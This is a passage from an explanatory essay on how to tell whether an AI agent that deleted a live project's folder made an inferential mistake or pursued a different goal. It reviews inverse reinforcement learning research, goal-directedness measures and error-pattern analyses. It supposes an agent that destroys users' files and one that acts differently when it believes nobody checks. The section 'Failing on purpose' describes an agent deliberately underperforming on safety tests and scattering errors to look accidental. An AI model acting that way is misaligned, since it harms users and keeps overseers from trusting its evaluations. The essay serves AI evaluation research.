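| Indifferent: produces the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wanted nothing and was following a fixed script |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | Issuing that command at that moment was all the agent wanted |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | The agent hated deleting A7, and it always does what it hates most |

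They do well for the following reason:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only one short extra instruction to become a program for the policy.
2. Given the policy, another short instruction builds any of the three absurd pairs. The greedy one needs little more than "reward 1 if the policy takes this action, otherwise 0".
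3. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair of all.

What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. The result holds for languages that can express these instructions briefly. Counting running time as well as length doesn't favor the sensible pair, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

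Excluding these three pairs by hand would still leave another problem. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as if it were its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two reversals cancel. If "wants live projects intact and plans fairly well" fits the A7 agent, so does "wants live projects destroyed and plans so badly that it usually protects them". The second description is about as short as the first.

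Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair contains detailed information about mistakes. In one experiment, people were reminded of the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits influenced what they would pay for goods. A sensible pair for these people has to imply how strong the effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need no such detail, because the first two imply that the agent never makes a mistake, and the third implies that it is equally wrong at every step.

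### Would the same argument rule out physics?

A critic replied that this argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would make simplicity useless for finding the laws of physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists also explain what they see with a pair, laws and initial conditions, and absurd versions are just as easy to construct. One version leaves the initial conditions empty and has a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Another puts the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. A short instruction builds either pair from the history, so both are close to the minimum length.

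The reply exposes a gap in the argument, which is that a pair can be close to the minimum complexity without being the simplest. Suppose the shortest program for the A7 agent's policy works by calculating what a fairly competent agent would do if it wanted space while keeping live projects intact. Each absurd pair contains the policy, so its shortest program would contain that calculation plus some extra code, and a search for the simplest pair would find the sensible one first. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that a shorter program for the policy exists. Their arguments mostly show that the sensible pair is complicated, but an explanation can be complicated, as the laws of physics are, and still be the simplest available.

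Their best response is that the sensible pair has to yield both the policy and the record of mistakes. If nobody can easily compute the mistakes from the policy, a program that yields both must be longer than one that yields only the policy. But the dispute is over whether the mistakes are easy to compute, so the conjecture remains open.

Even if the critic is right about the conjecture, simplicity alone won't settle the A7 case. "Wants occupied space and takes the action that scores lowest" is about as simple as "wants free space and takes the action that scores highest", because a program to find the smallest number is as long as a program to find the largest. Neither description is a needlessly complicated version of the other. We reject the one with occupied space because we assume that agents tend to get what they want, which is an assumption about planners rather than simplicity.

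Physicists can also set up new initial conditions and check whether the same laws still hold. The equivalent for an agent would be to keep its planner and give it a different reward. Nobody can do this to a person at will, but with an AI agent we can at least try, by changing the instruction. If we told the A7 agent to delete only what live projects use, and it left A7 alone because it thought Heron was defunct, it would have made the same error under the opposite goal. This would be good evidence that the fault is in the planner, provided the new instruction changed what the agent was pursuing.

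Armstrong and Mindermann describe another way to choose between explanations, which is to look inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and his confident betting may have convinced her that he has the one hand that beats hers. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites here. If we could read Alice's algorithm and saw that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. Developers can read an AI system's program and weights, but the numbers inside a neural network are not labelled, and the poker example works only because Alice's variables have names such as "board" and "win".

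### What an assumption about the planner buys

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They point out that programmers may build in such assumptions without noticing. They also posit that anyone who knows both the policy and the planner can work out the reward, apart from preferences that could never affect behavior.

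*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behavior as the result of both beliefs and rewards, and describes a similar trade-off between them. If researchers know the reward, as with a server who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, they can more easily infer the server's beliefs. If they instead assume that the server's beliefs match the real probabilities, they can narrow down the rewards, but a family of rewards will still fit the behavior unless they restrict the rewards too.

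In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) jointly inferred the preferences, beliefs and biases of simulated agents that walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. An agent may wrongly believe that a restaurant is open. It may also be inconsistent over time, preferring the Vegetarian Cafe from a distance but wanting a donut when it gets near the donut store. Only some agents foresee this temptation. Their program computes a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the agent's path.

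In one example, the agent takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe. It may have been avoiding the donut store. But if the Noodle Shop is closed, the agent may have wanted noodles, walked to the shop without knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe. The program keeps both explanations and gives the second more weight if the agent probably believed the Noodle Shop was open.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. When 120 people rated explanations of the paths, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Another 71 people, who didn't know what the agent believed, wrote their own explanations and agreed with the program on the three most likely kinds. A third group of 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent really preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought it did. A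 program that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. However, the 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a different weakness, closer to the one we suspect in the A7 agent. The agent in the paper searches only a limited number of possibilities, acts on a partial plan, and then plans again. In one game it wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It may waste a key on the first door and then be unable to reach the gem it wants. An observer who assumes the agent plans well would take this as evidence that it wanted another gem.

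In a pilot study with eight people, the program's inferences correlated at 0.89 with human ones, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that allows only for random slips. Three quarters of the way through an agent's path, the program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The standard method did so 33% of the time, no better than chance, mainly because its calculations hadn't finished. A version of the standard method that had seen the paths in advance scored 80%. In this game, then, the limited planner helped largely by making the calculation feasible.

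The same experiments show that the program's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it assumes the right planner. In a second game, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and the program was right 87% of the time when it assumed the same rule of thumb the agents used to judge their progress. When the agents used a cruder rule than the program assumed, its accuracy fell to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the agents' behavior, which was more random and so harder to interpret. On paths from five human players, the program was right 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in the word game.

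*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. Its agents could temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one, plan badly, or carry out the wrong action. These roughly match the misread instruction, the missed inference and the slip in the A7 case. One agent meant to spell "pear" but stacked the letters as "paer". Human observers recognized the goal as soon as the four letters were in place. A model that allowed only for random slips rated "reap" more likely, because "paer" is fewer moves away from "reap" than from "pear".

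Across all the examples, the full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 in the gem game (18 people) and 0.86 in the word game (27 people). Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including wrong actions in both games. People were much better at inferring goals than at diagnosing errors. In the word game they noticed 70% of the mistakes but correctly identified wrong actions only 20% of the time. So we might be right that the A7 agent wanted to protect live projects and still be wrong about why it failed.

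These experiments show that a program can recover goals from flawed behavior if it has a reasonable model of the flaws, but not that the same model fits the flaws of a language model. Evans et al. and Alanqary et al. judge success by agreement with people, and a program that matches our intuitions about mistakes will also match our errors when software fails in a way that no person would. The program also chose goals from short lists, of three to twenty items in the experiments by Zhi-Xuan et al., so it never had to generate a goal that wasn't listed.

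### Newer methods

Recent work removes some of these restrictions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the fixed list with goals written as short computer programs, and *AutoToM* (2025) automatically proposes a model of the agent and then adjusts it. Earlier methods assumed that the agent's policy stays the same, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with agents that are still learning. This matters if an agent changes its behavior after reading about renamed projects partway through a cleanup.

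*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to language models. It computes a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a model's behavior, and treats a wide spread as a warning that the behavior is ambiguous. But the calculation assumes a particular formula linking rewards to behavior, so a narrow spread indicates a clear goal only if that formula is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no simple formula can fully capture how human preferences lead to behavior. They derive exact conditions for how far an agent can depart from each standard formula before inferences about its reward go wrong.

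Okcu and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations in a language model. Besides inferring how much the model valued each position, they estimated from its internal activity where it thought it was on the grid. They could then split the value lost by a move into two parts:

Total loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The belief–action gap is how much worse the move was than the best one available given the model's own beliefs and values. The rest of the loss comes from the model not knowing exactly where it was. When the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, the average loss was 0.681, of which 0.467 was belief–action gap. After reasoning, the loss fell to 0.582 and the gap to 0.268. The model's moves fitted its beliefs better, even though its position had become harder to read from its internal activity.

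If the A7 agent deleted the folder because it wanted only to free space, this measure should show no gap, since deletion was the best action by its own values. If it had the facts about Kestrel but didn't act on them, the gap should be large. But Okcu and colleagues had to infer the model's values from its moves, assuming that it usually picks moves it values and errs at random. An agent that always overlooked renamed projects would look as if it valued deleting them, so the theorem's problem still applies to any mistake that is consistent enough.

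Some uncertainty would remain even if we knew an AI's goal and knew that it planned perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects the patients it was trained on. It must then choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything we have observed but lead to opposite choices. Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when observers can rule out some actions in a new setting. They also prove that we can't infer from an AI's behavior alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be, so developers need other evidence to determine whether it knowingly caused harm.

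### The calculation for A7

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the cleanup we give a probability of 0.8 that the agent has the user's goal but may fail to connect Heron with Kestrel, and 0.2 that it wants to free up space whatever the damage. These add up to 1 because we are leaving out slips and misread instructions. Suppose also that the first kind of agent deletes A7 with a probability of 0.3, and the second kind with a probability of 0.95.

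To update on the deletion, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of what happened, then divide by the total:

P(mistake | deletion) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.43 ≈ 0.56

The deletion lowers the probability of a mistake from 0.8 to 0.56, which is evidence against the agent but far from conclusive.

Suppose we restore A7 from a backup, tell the agent that a live project uses it, and run the cleanup again. An agent with the user's goal should now spare the folder with probability 0.98. How much we learn depends on what an agent with the different goal would do. It might almost always ignore the warning, or it might often comply, perhaps because it expects someone to check. The table uses the weights 0.24 and 0.19 from the first step.

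| Chance that an agent with the different goal complies | What the A7 agent does | Weight for a mistake | Weight for a different goal | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Spares A7 | 0.24 × 0.98 | 0.19 × 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 5% | Deletes A7 again | 0.24 × 0.02 | 0.19 × 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 60% | Spares A7 | 0.24 × 0.98 | 0.19 × 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 60% | Deletes A7 again | 0.24 × 0.02 | 0.19 × 0.40 | 0.06 |

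A second deletion is strong evidence of a different goal, whether an agent with that goal would comply rarely or 60% of the time. Sparing the folder nearly rules out a different goal if such an agent would rarely comply. If it would comply 60% of the time, sparing the folder raises the probability of a mistake only from 0.56 to 0.67.

The assumption about compliance can matter more than the starting probabilities. If we had started with 0.5 for each explanation, sparing the folder would have raised the probability of a mistake to 0.86 at 5% compliance but lowered it to 0.34 at 60%. Two investigators could therefore start from the same probabilities and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about compliance. If they agreed that an agent with the different goal rarely complies, they would reach similar conclusions even if one started from 0.5 and the other from 0.8.

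### Where the numbers would have to come from

Principles of charity can supply rough values for the **starting probabilities** (0.8 and 0.2 here), but records of similar agents would be better. *ConflictBench* (2026) has a judge read an agent's written reasoning and sort failed runs into insufficient capability and failures of value alignment. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) similarly uses written reasoning to separate harm that a computer-using agent planned from harm it caused through a capability limitation. Counts of each kind of failure could serve as starting points, if the written reasoning is a fair guide to what happened.

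However, such counts make it easy to use the same evidence twice. Suppose we find that 80% of past deletions like this one were mistakes. That 0.8 already accounts for the deletion, so we shouldn't lower it to 0.56 because the agent deleted something. We should start the second test at 0.8. If the agent then spares the folder, the probability of a mistake rises to 0.87, even at 60% compliance.

The 0.3 chance that an agent with the user's goal deletes A7 has to come from measuring how often the model misses such connections in equally long and cluttered tasks where it has nothing to gain by missing them. Suppose it made the connection in all forty tests. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one failure and one success to the record, would put the chance of a miss at 1 in 42, or about 0.024. The first deletion alone would then reduce the probability of a mistake to 0.09.

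Developers could estimate the 0.95 chance that an agent with a different goal deletes A7 by training or instructing a copy of the agent to free space whatever the consequences and watching what it does. They need to specify the goal before they look at the log. Otherwise, someone could propose that the agent wanted to delete A7 the first time and spare it the second. That goal predicts both events with a probability of 1, just as the greedy pair in the theorem predicts everything, so it would become the most probable explanation unless its starting probability were very low.

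Experimenters can use the same tests to estimate the 0.98 chance that an agent with the user's goal complies once told, if they state the conclusion outright. The agent then doesn't have to infer it, so the remaining 0.02 covers slips and failures to take in a plain statement.

**The chance that an agent with a different goal complies**, given as 5% or 60%, is the hardest to estimate. Telling the agent that A7 is in use also tells it that the user is paying attention to A7. A copy trained to want space might comply less often than an agent that acquired the goal by accident and has also learned to please its users. Experiments that vary whether the agent expects anyone to check can narrow the range, but until someone runs them, an investigator should report the result for both figures.

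We can also use these probabilities to choose the next test. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible experiments by expected information gain, the average amount an experiment should reduce our uncertainty. The paper uses this measure to choose puzzles that reveal how far ahead an agent plans and how much it can remember, and finds that no single puzzle was best for every purpose.

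After the first deletion, our uncertainty about A7 is 0.99 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Telling the agent about the folder should remove about 0.78 bits if an agent with the different goal complies 5% of the time, but only 0.19 if it complies 60% of the time. Repeating the original cleanup without telling the agent anything should remove about 0.36. So if we suspect that an agent with the different goal would often comply when told about the folder, we should learn more by repeating the cleanup.

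That figure assumes that an agent with the user's goal has an independent 0.3 chance of deleting A7 in every run. The 0.3 could instead mean that three in ten such agents have a fixed blind spot and delete the folder every time. The incoherence measure that Hägele and colleagues use can distinguish these possibilities. If the blind spot is fixed, an agent that deleted A7 once because of it will do so again, and an agent whose only goal is to free space almost certainly will too. Repeating the cleanup would then give us almost no evidence about which of the two agents we have.

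## Measuring whether the system could have drawn the inference

To replace the invented 0.3 in the calculation for A7, developers have to test how often the agent fails to make connections like the one between Heron and Kestrel. But an agent can fail a test because it can't make the connection or because it isn't trying to, so developers again have to work out which explanation is right.

### What "could have" means

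A single trial doesn't show whether an agent has an ability, because an agent that deletes folders at random will sometimes spare the right one, and a capable agent can make a mistake. A philosophical proposal about AI capabilities, adapted from older work on human abilities, addresses both problems. It holds that a model can do something if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output was aimed at the task, which doesn't imply any inner effort.

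We can check whether the model was trying by making small changes to the scenario. An agent that is trying to spare live projects should change its decision about A7 if Kestrel shuts down, but not if the user says "clear some room" instead of "free disk space". An evaluator then excludes the runs where the model wasn't trying and counts its successes in the rest.

Suppose the A7 agent does 50 cleanups, each with one renamed live project, and deletes that project's folder in 15 of them. If it was trying to spare live projects in all 50, it succeeded 70% of the time and sometimes misses the inference. If it wasn't trying in the 15 runs that went wrong, it succeeded in all 35 runs where it tried, and could have drawn the inference in the other 15 too. We wanted to use the agent's ability as evidence of whether it was trying, but we can't measure that ability without first knowing in which runs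 it tried.

Making small changes doesn't remove this circularity. News that Kestrel has shut down won't affect what the agent does with A7 if it never connected Heron with Kestrel, or if it doesn't care about live projects. The check therefore classes both kinds of agent as not trying.

A better approach is to test separately whether the agent cares about live projects and whether it can infer which folders they use. To test the first, we can put each project's current status beside its folder, so the agent has nothing to infer, and see whether it spares the live ones. To test the second, we can give it the two documents and ask which folders live projects use, with no cleanup to do, so it has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The question shouldn't mention Heron's new name, because that would give the agent the connection it needs to infer, as the mention of Gretl did for Lucille.

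An agent that connects the names in a two-page test has the general ability to draw the inference "under some suitable conditions," which is a reason for engineers to keep the model. But to explain the deletion, we need to know how often it makes the connection forty steps into a cleanup.

### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned separate testing into a measure. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it in four steps:

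1. Split a task into subtasks and test the model on each one alone.
2. Use the results to simulate the score of an agent that applies those abilities fully to the whole task.
3. Find the score of an agent that acts at random.
4. Give the model the whole task and see where its actual score falls between the other two.

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

For example, suppose an agent has to clean up 24 folders and scores a point for each one it rightly keeps or deletes. Tossing a coin for each folder would score 12 on average. Suppose the separate tests predict that an agent making full use of its skills would score 18. If the agent scores 15, its goal-directedness is (15 − 12) / (18 − 12) = 0.5. The six folders beyond its abilities don't count against it. A result above 1 would mean that the tests had underestimated the agent's abilities, and a result below 0 would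 mean that it did worse than chance.

Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks about building towers from three to five blocks. In one task, the model didn't know the blocks' heights and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%. To predict the full-use score, the researchers took the errors the model made when it only had to estimate a block's height, added them to the true heights, and worked out which two blocks it would have chosen. Another task gave the heights and asked for two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also required the model to build the towers, while the program replaced some of its actions with random ones and interrupted it with excerpts from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands.

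Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger tasks were longer, but their length did not explain the drop. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

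The researchers also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Neither message contains any information about blocks, so inability probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. But the encouraged model still did much worse than its separate skills predicted. The rest of the shortfall could come from a failure to combine those skills, or from a reluctance that encouragement doesn't change.

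Everitt and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect poor planning if a model doesn't see how the subtasks fit together. In their logs, the models nearly always had the right general approach, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. This limitation is serious for A7 because an agent may be able to trace A7 to Heron, and Heron to Kestrel, without thinking to do one after the other. It would then get a low score because of the inferential failure we are trying to distinguish from a different goal. To avoid this, one of the subtasks has to be the whole inference from folder to live project.

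A low score can also reflect a competing goal. Developers may have trained the models to give short outputs and finish promptly, which would discourage taking a tenth measurement. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a score of 0.5 could come from an agent that can't combine its skills or from one that has a competing goal of finishing quickly.

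The scores come from models tested in March and April 2025. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Evaluators can still use the method on newer models, provided the tasks divide into parts they can test separately.

### Judging an agent by its own map

Everitt and colleagues compared a model's behaviour with what it could do, while Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared behaviour with what the model seemed to believe. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, the model Okcu and colleagues later studied, the full layout of a grid as text and had it find its way to a goal square. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the task equally hard, made no significant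 difference.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a classifier to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity before the model began reasoning. The resulting map was about 70% accurate. It usually placed the goal and the agent within two squares of their true positions, but it was vague about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The figure ranged from 37.4% on the grids with the most walls to 88.4% on grids with few.

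An observer who knew only the real grid might take those moves as evidence that the agent had a different goal. But more than half of them led toward the goal on the agent's own map. We would like similar evidence for A7, where a decoded belief that no live project uses the folder would make the deletion look like a mistake.

This evidence calls for caution, though, because a random move on an open grid often has a good chance of being right, so some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5% on average), which is odd if the decoded map was guiding them. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they placed the agent and the goal on the single most probable square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded map fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but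 allowing more squares also makes a match easier.

It is also unclear whether the model used the decoded information at all. Okcu and colleagues altered its internal activity to represent the agent or the goal in a different place, but this gave them limited control over its choices. The choices changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once. Changing the written reasoning worked better. When they gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to choose, its move followed the transplanted text.

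### A desire for keys, or a habit

On some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that the model needed to open a door. The model collected the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were the best available. But 75% of the remaining moves went toward the key, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

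The 75% figure is weak evidence that the model wanted the key, because it covers only a few mistakes and a random step would often go toward the key too. A model that wanted the key for its own sake should also have picked it up in far more than 17% of runs, since the key was in plain view. If the model had a desire for keys, it was weak enough that the goal square usually outweighed it.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its task doesn't always suppress this association. That sounds more like a habit than a desire. Everitt and colleagues describe how psychologists distinguish the two. Goal-directed behavior depends on the value of its outcome, while habitual behavior is relatively insensitive to it. If the model still drifted toward keys after learning that picking one up would lose it points, that would suggest a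 habit, whereas a desire would be more plausible if it went around walls to reach a useless key.

A mistaken inference could also explain the drift. The instructions described what keys and doors do, so the model may have assumed that it needed the key without checking whether the grid had a door.

The A7 agent could also be acting from habit. In the cleanups it learned from, a command that lists large folders may nearly always come just before one that deletes them. The agent might then delete A7 because that is the usual next step, without wanting to free space regardless of the consequences or having formed a view about who uses the folder. Such a habit is neither an inferential failure nor a different goal, although it could stop the agent from making the inference. Everitt and colleagues met a related problem when they treated the number of measurements a model took as a sign of its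 persistence, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

### Scattered errors and directed errors

If we can't decode an agent's beliefs, we can still look at the pattern of its errors. Hägele and colleagues, whose split of error into bias and variance we applied to A7 earlier, gave models the same question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, their version of the split is:

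E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = D(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[D(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives the options on one run, and *f̄* is a kind of average of *f* over all runs. E means the average over runs, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right, the bias, measures how far *f̄* is from *y*. The second, the variance, measures how far single runs are from *f̄* on average. As before, incoherence is the variance's share of the error.

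We saw earlier that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the main experiments, which group questions by how long models reason about them, don't establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that grouping questions this way also selects for difficulty. They partly address this by comparing runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had more incoherent errors than shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This still doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer once its reasoning has become incoherent.

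In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

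Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Developers could apply this to A7 by running many copies of the agent up to the point of deletion and having them vote. The vote would probably save the folder if only a few copies failed, by chance, to connect the two names. It would not help if the copies shared a misconception or a goal.

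*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, criticizes the paper's definition of "incoherence." Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost wholly incoherent even though it makes hardly any errors, while a rock is perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away models that scheme deceptively. In the comments, someone who is apparently one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstates what the results imply for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that he expects simple measurements to predict the errors of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

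RobertM's objection matters for A7 because a high share of variance doesn't rule out a goal. The agent in our earlier example, which deletes A7 in 10 runs out of 100, has an incoherence of 0.9, so its deletions look like accidents. But suppose all ten happened in the only ten runs in which the agent had read that nobody would check its work. Within those runs, its incoherence is 0, and the deletions are a consistent response to a condition we had not separated out.

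We need to know which way the errors go to tell a consistent misconception from a different goal. Suppose we test three agents on 20 folders that look abandoned but belong to live projects that have been renamed, and 20 that look active but belong to projects that have ended.

| Agent | Live projects' folders deleted | Ended projects' folders kept | Same folders each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes loses track of names | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | No |
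| Always relies on an out-of-date list | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Mostly |
| Wants space, whatever the damage | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Mostly |

The bias-variance split distinguishes the agent in the top row from the other two, but we need the middle columns to distinguish the out-of-date list from the desire for space. Even those columns can mislead us, because an agent that believes every renamed project has shut down would delete nearly everything in both groups, just like an agent that wants only space. To tell these two apart, we would have to question the agent about renamed projects or correct the belief.

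Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model's behavior is from its training objective and how far that objective is from what the developers intended. They think their tasks involved no meaningful gap of the second kind, so we can't infer from their results how often an agent with a badly chosen reward will make mistakes that look accidental. If developers had rewarded the A7 agent for every gigabyte it freed, the gap between that reward and what they intended could account for most of its errors. The researchers worry that such errors would come to dominate as models improve, because more capable models would pursue the flawed objective more accurately.

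### Right conclusion, wrong action

If an agent writes that a live project uses A7 and then deletes the folder, it drew the inference, so it was capable of drawing it. That makes a different goal more likely, but language models also act against their own correct conclusions surprisingly often in tasks where nobody suspects a different goal.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma2 27B play a game in which each of several buttons gives an uncertain reward. The aim was to collect as much as possible in 50 turns. A good strategy sometimes tries a neglected button, because it may turn out to be the best. The researchers told the model to use a standard formula that adds a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried, and to press the button with the highest result. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time. Even with a correct calculation, it pressed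 that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this last figure as 64%.)

These errors lean in a consistent direction, so an interpreter could say that the model wanted a safe reward now more than a large total later, or that it had a habit of repeating what had worked. Schmied and colleagues found that when the model had to try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard strategy. This result fits a model that wants a large total but is bad at exploring. It also fits a model that always wants the best immediate reward, because once it has tried every button, the one that has given the best reward so far is probably the best overall. Training smaller versions of the model on rewards from the game made them explore more, but still too little.

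The researchers tested only small and medium-sized models, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, showed up only through noisy signs. Each week the model had to write down what it thought was happening before it placed an order.

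Deb and Krishnan compared the model's costs with those of two automatic policies. One ignored the signs and scored 0. The other scored 1 by calculating the probability of each hidden problem from the information the model received, but it also used the true odds of each kind of problem, which the model had only in general terms. This comparison is fairer than one with a policy that can see the hidden problems, which would penalize the model for not knowing things it had no way to learn.

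All four models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of them did worse than the policy that ignored the signs, even though those two identified problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their records suggest that they spent more on protection than it was worth.

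An interpreter could say that those two models cared more about full shelves than about low costs. A poor sense of how much protection is worth buying would lead to the same orders, and that is an inferential failure at a later step. A manager who knows that the port is congested still has to work out what to order. Many people would stop ordering until the port clears, which was an expensive mistake in this simulation because goods ordered during the congestion arrive as it ends. The A7 agent might likewise write that Kestrel is live and delete its folder anyway because it wrongly assumes that Kestrel has another copy of the files. A correct statement about the project therefore doesn't show that the agent made every inference it needed.

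*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a comparable gap in games against an opponent. Models earned less than they could have if they had played the best response to their own beliefs, including beliefs they had stated. This comparison assumes that the models wanted the highest payoff. A model that preferred an even split would show the same gap without making a mistake. As with the gap Okcu and colleagues measured, whether this one shows a mistake depends on the goal we ascribe to the model.

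We learn more by finding out what narrows the gap. In *From Knowing to Acting*, models with time to reason were much better at calling the tools they knew they needed. If they had been avoiding tools on purpose, there is no obvious reason why time to reason would have made them stop. For A7, we could let the agent reason before each deletion. If it then spares the folders it has described as live, it had probably been failing to use what it knew.

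### Failing on purpose

All of these methods assume that the agent does its best in at least some of the tests. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals might fail a safety test when failing serves those goals. An agent whose goal was to keep deleting live projects' folders would benefit from seeming bad at keeping track of names, because its users would then blame the damage on confusion.

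Such an agent could get a perfect score for goal-directedness. In the earlier example, the agent scored 15 when its results on separate tests of its skills predicted 18. If it also held back in those tests, so that they predicted only 15, its goal-directedness would be (15 − 12) / (15 − 12) = 1, and it would look like an agent of modest ability doing its best. It could also scatter its mistakes so that they looked accidental.

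If the agent reliably connects renamed projects under realistic conditions, it has the ability to do so, but a failure shows only that it didn't make the connection in those tests. The failure could be deliberate, although a poor result alone is no evidence of that, since most poor results have more ordinary causes.

Investigators can learn more from cases where the agent has a reason to succeed, such as when tracing a new name would let it delete a large folder. If it traces names reliably only in those cases, inability is a poor explanation for its other failures. We still wouldn't know whether it was holding back on purpose or its desire for space was distorting its reasoning, as in Davidson's cases of wishful thinking.

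## Changing the situation to separate the explanations

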